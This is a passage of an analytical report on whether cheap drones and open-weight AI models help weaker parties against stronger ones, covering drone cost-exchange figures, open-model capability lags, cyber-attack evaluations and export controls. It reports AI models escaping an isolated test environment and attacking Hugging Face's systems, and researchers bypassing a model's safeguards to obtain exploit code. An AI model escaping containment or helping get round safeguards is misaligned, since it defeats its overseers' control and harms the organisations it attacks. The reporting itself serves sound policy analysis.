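Ukraine has factories, a large army and rich allies, so its experience is weaker evidence about what rebels can do. But Russia badly outgunned it after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and small drones partly made up for that. An officer in one of Ukraine's leading drone units told Air Force Times that strike drones account for 60 to 70 percent of confirmed hits on Russian troops and equipment. Drones have helped Ukraine hold its lines but have not enabled it to win back most of its occupied land. *Cheap drones are reshaping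 modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026) quotes James Patton Rogers, an expert on drone warfare, who calls the outcome a "brutal attritional stalemate".

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia no longer builds those types of bomber, so even ten would be a serious loss.

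If each drone cost $2,000, the 117 used cost $234,000 in total. That excludes about eighteen months of preparation by a professional intelligence service, which few rebel groups could match. The raid also didn't reduce Russia's bombardment of Ukraine, which came mostly from ground-launched drones and grew that summer.

Ukraine depends on outsiders for money, interceptor missiles and communications. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces had obtained illicitly. Air Force Times reports that some Ukrainian units also lost their connections.

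### What it costs to stop a Shahed

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* used Ukrainian air force reports on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90 percent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets. At an assumed price of $35,000 each, Russia therefore spent

$35,000 ÷ 0.10 = $350,000

for each target struck. The cheapest Russian missile by this measure, the Kh-22, cost about $1 million per target. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, so a defender who fires one at a Shahed has a cost-exchange ratio of about 85.

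Ukraine rarely pays that price. It stops many Shaheds with heavy machine guns or by interfering with their satellite navigation. CSIS lacked the detail to calculate what these methods cost per drone stopped.

The price of the attacking drone is also uncertain. CSIS found estimates from $20,000 to $80,000. Phenomenal World argues that Iran may build a Shahed for between $4,000 and $7,000, citing one academic in Tehran and a comparison of American and Iranian tractor prices. Across these estimates, a $4 million Patriot interceptor costs between 50 and 1,000 times as much as the drone.

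As with roadside bombs, a price ratio also leaves out the harm a successful attack would do. In 2026 Iran destroyed the radar of an American missile-defence battery. Such a radar can cost about $500 million, according to CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*, so a $4 million missile that saved one would be well worth its price.

Shaheds are an expensive way to deliver a heavy payload. By CSIS's figures, a Shahed carries 110 pounds and a Kh-22 missile about 2,200, so Russia paid roughly $3,200 per pound delivered by drone and $450 per pound delivered by missile. Drones are better suited to attacking many fragile targets, such as power substations, than a few strong ones.

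A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money to buy them. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. Russia said in 2026 that it aimed to make up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and soon controlled much of its airspace. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire of 7 April, half of them at the United Arab Emirates. The defenders stopped about 90 percent, so roughly 440 got through.

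Firing one $4 million Patriot interceptor at each of the 4,400 drones would have cost $17.6 billion, less than 2 percent of a year's American military spending. The United States could have afforded that, but it did not have enough interceptors. It had 2,330 when the war began, according to a CSIS estimate in The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026). Building 4,400 would take more than seven years at the 2025 rate of production.

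The defenders generally kept Patriots for missiles and used aircraft, helicopters and short-range weapons against drones, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. But El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* reports that the Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones, though American forces fired few or none and instead used air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million.

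By the end of July the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen below 850. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its main interceptors since June 2025 and that replacing them would take at least five years, according to Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). American forces saved these interceptors mostly for missiles, so they probably fired far more of them at Iran's ballistic missiles than at its drones.

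Iranian drones scored more than twice as many hits as missiles in the war's first weeks, according to JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026). One drone killed six American service members in Kuwait. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* (2026) estimates that Iranian missiles and drones did $4 billion to $9.4 billion of damage to American bases, but finds little evidence that the damage restricted American operations.

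The attacks did more harm to the world economy, cutting Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 percent and stopping commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Russia launched more than twice as many drones at Ukraine in nearly the same weeks, and a similar share were intercepted, but they had no comparable effect. The Washington Institute attributes the difference to geography, since many critical targets in the Gulf are only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites. A weaker party that is not near a vital shipping lane could not expect its drones to have the same effect.

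American commanders said bombing had reduced Iran's launches by more than 90 percent. Iran and its allies were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day in early April. The ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran attacked tankers, and the United States again blockaded Iran's ports.

By early December neither side had won. Swan and colleagues report that Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 commercial ships under American protection in the second half of November. Iran had also brought down 69 large American drones since February, worth more than $1.3 billion in total. *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*, in International Business Times, cites a ship tracker that showed about five ships a day passing through the strait, down from 85 before the war. The tracker misses ships that do not broadcast their position, and the American military says it has protected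 more than 4,000 crossings in recent months.

Iran has suffered much more than its opponents. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, and it has lost its navy, many of its weapons factories and, by CSIS's count, about 1,700 civilians. Its officials privately admit that they cannot destroy American warships. After nine months, Iran can still use drones and missiles to inflict harm that the United States has been unable to prevent, though these weapons have not protected Iran from the United States.

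### Interceptor drones and faster Shaheds

Ukraine's most successful defense against the Shahed has been an even cheaper drone that chases it and rams it or explodes beside it. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited these interceptors with more than 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February 2026. Nationwide, they accounted for about a third of all aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, Air Force Times reports.

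An interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds a little over 60 percent of the time, according to Ukrainian officials. At that rate, destroying one Shahed takes about 1.7 interceptors on average and costs $5,000 to $8,300. In February, however, interceptors made about 6,300 flights and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or about four flights for each drone destroyed. Some interceptors may have found no target and returned. If every flight had used up an interceptor, destroying each drone would have cost $13,000 to $21,000.

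Both results are below $35,000, so the cost-exchange ratio is below 1 and meets Nitze's test, excluding the cost of crews and radars. But against a Shahed that costs Iran only $4,000 to $7,000, the ratio could be from about 0.7 to 5.

Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of Russian missiles and drones in December 2025 and 89.9 percent in March 2026, according to The Insider's *Turning the tide on a budget* (2026). Russia responded with a jet-powered Shahed. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi report in *A war of drones* (2026) that Russia launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine's leaders had failed to prepare for them. Ukraine shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and 83 percent of Russian drones in late November, according to its *Ukrainian air defense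 forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped | All drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% | 83% |

The November figure for propeller drones includes decoys, so the two rows are not exactly comparable. All these numbers come from Ukraine's military, which has reason to report success.

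A fall in the interception rate from 90 to 75 percent raises the number of drones that get through from 10 to 25 in every hundred. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones got past the defences in the last week of November, compared with roughly 70 of all other types. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones that week, a pace of about 4,800 a month. According to an expert cited in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones*, Russia had planned to be making at least 3,000 a month by the end of the year.

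Both sides in this contest adapt within months. Ukraine's interceptors gained the advantage in spring, Russia's jet drones had reversed it by July, and Ukraine's results were improving again by November. Soviet engineers, by comparison, took about a year to counter the Stinger. A weaker party that cannot redesign its equipment every few months would soon fall behind.

The United States had watched this for years but was slow to act. Dara Massicot, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that American bases in the Gulf lacked cheap, layered defences when the war with Iran began, despite many conferences and working groups on the subject.

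### When the stronger side builds the cheap weapon

Russia is much stronger than Ukraine, yet it is now the largest user of the Shahed drone. It bought the design from Iran and moved production to a complex at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Its drones force Ukraine to spend money and stay alert every night, much as roadside bombs forced the Americans to.

The United States has copied the Shahed as well. It developed its version, LUCAS, in eighteen months and first used it in combat against Iran. LUCAS was not yet in serial production, according to CSIS's review of the war's costs. Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak until someone finds an answer, by which he meant a countermeasure. Stronger states have also responded to drones by adopting them, and they can make more of them than weaker parties can.

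Mass production does not guarantee results, even for the stronger side. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports that Russia launched 7,947 short-range attack drones of two types in the week to 4 November 2026, and that Ukraine said it had stopped 7,225 of them, or 91 percent. By that count, Ukraine failed to stop 722 drones, about 100 a day.

### Precise mass and its critics

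Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the large-scale use of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". He and Lauren Kahn argue it gives new options to minor powers and armed groups, and will become as normal a part of war as the machine gun. They estimate that defenders often spend five to a hundred times as much as the attacker. They also think the strongest countries could benefit just as much by investing in such weapons, which receive less than 0.5 percent of the American defence budget.

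Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, have long doubted that drones help weaker parties much. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that an effective drone force needs advanced industry, skilled organisation and supporting infrastructure as well as aircraft. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which they wrote with Antonio Calcara and others, examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones did well there against poor or badly run air defences, but a competent defender could find them and shoot them down. The article concluded that drones had not put weak and strong forces on equal terms.

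Interception rates of 80 to 90 percent in both Ukraine and the Gulf support the Gillis' argument, and so do the systems needed to achieve them. Ukraine's defence relies on acoustic sensors, radars, jammers and a shared digital map that directs crews to their targets. The Ukrainian drone officer said his interceptor teams most needed better radar. Industry and organisation matter for the attacker too. Iran could keep launching drones under heavy bombing partly because it had universities, parts suppliers and an industry that builds more than a million cars a year.

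The wars of 2026 fit the Gillis' broader conclusion less well. The drones they studied in 2022 were mostly reusable aircraft costing millions of dollars, which a side could not afford to lose in large numbers. When an attacker can launch thousands, a defence that stops nine in ten still lets hundreds through, and in the Gulf those hundreds helped close a shipping lane. In March, Horowitz and Kahn expected this kind of pressure and warned that the Gulf states might run short of air defences within a week if Iran could keep launching. Iran's launches fell sharply, and the defences held until the ceasefire, although several countries' stocks ran low.

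Horowitz's case is stronger for states, including fairly poor ones, than for armed groups. Islamic State and Myanmar's resistance both surprised better-equipped armies, but both lost much of their advantage within about two years. A population facing its own government would probably find the Gillis' conditions even harder to meet, because the government can close workshops and search imports.

### China and the supply of parts

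Almost every user of small drones depends on China. DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and Chinese factories dominate production of the batteries, motors and magnets that other makers need. Ukraine and Russia have both built their drones largely from Chinese parts.

China has begun to use its position as a supplier. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for certain drones and components. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. China denied taking sides. Harasym and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre in early 2026.

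Western governments have been much less successful at controlling electronics. One study cited by CSIS linked over 80 percent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through intermediary firms that evaded sanctions. Ordinary chips go into so many products that a buyer can usually find another seller. Motors and batteries come from fewer places, and customs officers can recognise a finished drone more easily than its parts.

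States can reduce their dependence on imported parts with time and money. Ukrainian firms now make more parts at home, and The Insider reports that 85 percent of one interceptor's components are Ukrainian. A contact in Tehran told Phenomenal World that Iran now assembles all the key components of the Shahed domestically.

No single company or government can cut off the world's supply of drone parts, so small drones are harder to stop at the source than the Stinger missile was. But rebel groups have fewer ways to replace a lost supplier, and in Myanmar, China only had to make drones scarcer for one side than for the other.

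Governments can also restrict drones at home. Since 2017, China has required owners of all but the lightest drones to register under their real names. Registration would not stop a group from building its own drones, but it lets the police identify the owners of ready-made ones.

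## How far open AI models trail the strongest ones

Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can copy the file and nobody can recall it. Customs officers can't block these open-weight models as they can drone motors, so the models pass the test of self-reliance that the Stinger missile failed. On most estimates, their capabilities trail those of the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, by three to seven months. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast the best models are improving and what people want to do with them. Running the largest open models also requires very expensive computers.

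### Lag and capability gap

Lag is the time by which open-weight models trail frontier models in reaching the same capability. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them on the same day. Let F(t) be the score of the best frontier model at time t. If open models reach each score L years later, the best open model scores F(t − L), and the gap is

F(t) − F(t − L) ≈ r × L

where r is the number of points the frontier gains in a year. With a lag of four months and a frontier that gains 14 points a year, roughly its recent pace on a widely used index, the gap is 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points. If the frontier gained 70 points a year, the same lag would produce a gap of about 23.

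| Lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 70 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 23.3 |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 40.8 |
| 12 months | 14 | 70 |

The lag matters most to people who need a fixed level of ability. Someone who wants to translate a banned book can do it as soon as an open model translates well enough, however good the strongest models are by then. In a direct contest, the gap in ability matters more. If progress at the frontier sped up, a group trying to find the flaws in its own software before a government's model finds them could fall further behind even if the lag stayed at four months.

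### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. No single test can track AI for long, because models soon answer almost every question correctly, and developers rarely go back to run old models on new tests. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, much as some exam boards do with pupils and questions. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a test is

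score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If a is 0.2, a model 8 points better scores 83 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. When it developed the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If that still holds, open models that trail by 5 points can handle tasks about half as long as frontier models can, and those that trail by 23 points can handle tasks about 4% as long.

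### Estimates of the lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the strongest models by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. The margin of error on the average lag ran from about one to five months. The lag also varied a good deal, and for a while in 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average for that year so far at four months and 8 points.

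At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of less than 5 points, but the actual gap is 8. Most of the discrepancy comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The 8-point gap is the difference between the best estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months, which would give a gap of 7 points. The frontier also advances in jumps, so multiplying the lag by the yearly rate gives only an approximate gap.

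Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the strongest models on both measures. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached the previous November. By best estimates, it was at least five months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, leaving Kimi K2.6 almost 8 points behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a shorter lag. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published its weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Users of open models therefore depend on Chinese companies much as drone builders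 depend on Chinese factories. If those companies stopped publishing new weights, people could keep the models they had, but on this measure the lag would almost double at once.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It estimated that open models trail by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems doubtful. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and in its own comparison of test scores, the gap fell almost to zero in February 2025 but had widened again to 3.3 percentage points by mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models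 match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

The lag seems to be somewhat longer in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a closed model from November 2025. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months.

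*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, used Epoch AI's cyber index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3. This later estimate of 6-7 months is at the high end of AISI's range, but the tests differed, so this does not show that the lag has grown. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

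| Published | What the tests measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General ability | 3 months | Raschka |

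### Private tests and unreleased models

Most of these estimates probably understate how far open models trail. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, or on very similar ones, which raises its score more than its ability. Across 17 tests, open models in 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. To protect private questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can lower the models' scores, and this may explain part of the difference.

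All the estimates are also too low because they count a closed model only from its release, when its developer has already had it for some time. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after that, the full gap is seven months, but the estimates count only four. Some models are never released. Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public test scores, and Raschka makes the same reservation about private models.

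Outsiders cannot measure this hidden part of the lag, but it can matter a great deal. Unreleased models, for example, found the weaknesses in internet cryptography months before the public heard of them. A ruler with access to such models would lead his opponents by more than any figure in the table.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

An open model that trails the strongest ones by a few months on average can still fail completely at a particular task. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights soon afterwards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model's cyber skills jointly with AISI that month.

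One test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent would do this badly about one time in twenty, but the difference in average steps makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

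No one was defending the network, and the testers had built in a route for the attacker, so one success does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run ministry. The American models normally refuse many such requests, but CAISI and AISI switched off their safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it, so the open model may be more useful to an ordinary user for this kind of work. The assessment measures the gap between what anyone can download and what a developer, or a government it trusts, can use without restrictions.

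Open models soon improved on Kimi K3's zero. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after the first model with that ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be highly capable. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

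Five months was long enough for closed models to help defenders. Anthropic's joint project to find software flaws used Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could access. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. That time benefits those with access to the closed model, and a movement that opposes its government is unlikely to be among them.

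### The hardware that open models need

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that a home computer with a good graphics card could run models as capable as the strongest ones from a year or less before. At 14 points of progress a year, that is a gap of up to 14 points. A dissident could therefore run AI of a fairly recent standard at home, where no company could read the questions or cut off the service.

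The best open models are far too large to run on a consumer graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. The most powerful consumer card of 2025 had 32 gigabytes of memory and a list price of about $2,000, so the weights alone would fill 49 cards costing about $98,000. In practice, Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's top data-centre chips, and a server with eight costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving many users.

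Open models that run on smaller machines are weaker. On the index that Mozilla used, which is not Epoch AI's, the best open model of any size was two or three points behind the best closed model in September 2026. The best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Even a model that fits on a single chip may not run on the consumer card. One of the better models of that size needs 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what the card has. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, described Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most people who hold a copy.

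The hardware has also become harder to buy. Retail prices of computer memory roughly tripled in the last months of 2025 as data centres bought up the supply, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory in 2026. Drone builders benefited from phone makers' demand, which made parts cheaper, but people who want to run models at home compete with data centres for memory and pay more for it.

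Renting a model avoids most of these costs, and almost any group can afford it. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Business Standard reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years.

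But renting a model brings back some of the dependence that open weights remove. The user needs an internet connection, a way to pay and a hosting company that will accept the work. Several companies can host the same weights, so no single company can cut the user off, but Iran's internet shutdowns would have blocked all the foreign hosts at once. A small model on a laptop would have kept working. A movement with friends abroad could rent a large model there, much as Soviet dissidents relied on foreign presses, but it would also have to get the results across the border, as they did.

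### Who has used open models, and for what

Businesses are the best-documented users of open models. Mozilla found that 57 percent of large companies used them and 73 percent used closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to AI, were open, and seven of those were Chinese. This shows that open models are useful, but not that they help anyone resist a stronger opponent.

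A stronger example comes from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and is much smaller than the leading laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its most capable models with reduced safeguards when the models escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies one of them as GLM-5.2. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind the frontier, but it still helped against more capable attackers.

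Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face also has expert staff and a business interest in open models.

Few weaker parties have such staff. Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that AI will make attacks cheaper much faster than poorly staffed organisations can improve their defences. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Organisations that leave known flaws unrepaired gain little from a free model that finds more.

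Small security firms are better placed to benefit from open models. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested them for their firm, Hacktron, because they worried that governments might restrict closed models or that developers might quietly make them worse at security work. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* reports that open models missed only a few more flaws than the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend open models to smaller states, as insurance against losing access to American systems.

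Criminals have gained too. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

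These gains do not carry over easily to political opponents, because a criminal can choose the weakest victim. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of success, a gang that attacks 1,000 companies can expect to break into ten. A movement that needs to get into a particular ministry has a 1 percent chance, and ministries are usually better defended than the average company. Criminals' victims are also mostly businesses and ordinary people, whose losses may not trouble a ruler much.

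Dissidents and rebels have used AI, but open language models played little part in the known cases. In February 2024, Belarus's exiled opposition put forward a chatbot built on ChatGPT, a closed system, as a mock candidate for parliament. That August, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that no reporter had to risk arrest by appearing on camera. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used mostly closed models to plan attacks. People who use open models privately have good reason not to publicise it, so the most relevant cases may be unknown.

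Outgunned armies have benefited more clearly from small, specialised models than from open language models. Ukrainian developers have adapted freely available image-recognition software to keep drones on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This software runs on a cheap chip and does one job, so the gap between open and frontier language models hardly affects it.

Governments can download the same weights. In February 2025 OpenAI described a surveillance tool, apparently of Chinese origin, that seemed to run on Meta's open Llama model. Most governments have no frontier developer of their own, so in many countries a ruler and his opponents may use the same open models. The ruler's models would then be no better than his opponents', but he could run many more copies and apply them to police files, phone records and camera footage that his opponents cannot see.

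## Who is delayed when governments restrict AI models

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to slow the spread of open models has to target the next release, the chips that train new models, or the companies that host them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

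The United States and China tried all of these controls in 2026, but the controls may not delay their intended targets. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only people with no other way to get a similar one.

### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users'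 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that these included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. If so, the order did not keep those abilities from anyone willing to switch models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the bypass exposed much more dangerous skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws.

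The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. By September both versions had successors. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

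Legal commentators saw the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. TechCentral reports that in the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

The directive did not apply to open-weight models and probably made them more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the Anthropic models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. Nobody could have cut off a company running downloaded weights on its own machines.

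### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a large model that met any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that examined the Chinese text:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
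- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would cover large or top-ranked models only if companies had trained them on data that China considers important to its security. ChinaTalk's reading is probably right, because *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, also treats the training data as a separate ground for control.

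The first condition would not yet cover any Chinese model, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but a company could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking condition would be harder to avoid, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count and a place in the top ten on a single measure could be enough.

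The draft has large exemptions. It would not cover weights that are already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services. Exports of open-source AI technology would go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. The draft would ban some exports outright, including tools that write malicious code capable of such attacks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

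These controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), although the consultation had ended on 15 November. However, since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing model weights, according to ChinaTalk. If open releases do need registration or an automatic licence, Beijing would know about each one in advance and could later refuse some of them.

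Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their new models. Alibaba may have withheld the weights for commercial reasons, and Moonshot still published those of its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. So far the proposed export ban seems to have reduced models' offensive cyber skills more than the number of releases. It could speed up some releases, because companies have a reason to publish before the rules become final.

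### The American rule on remote computing

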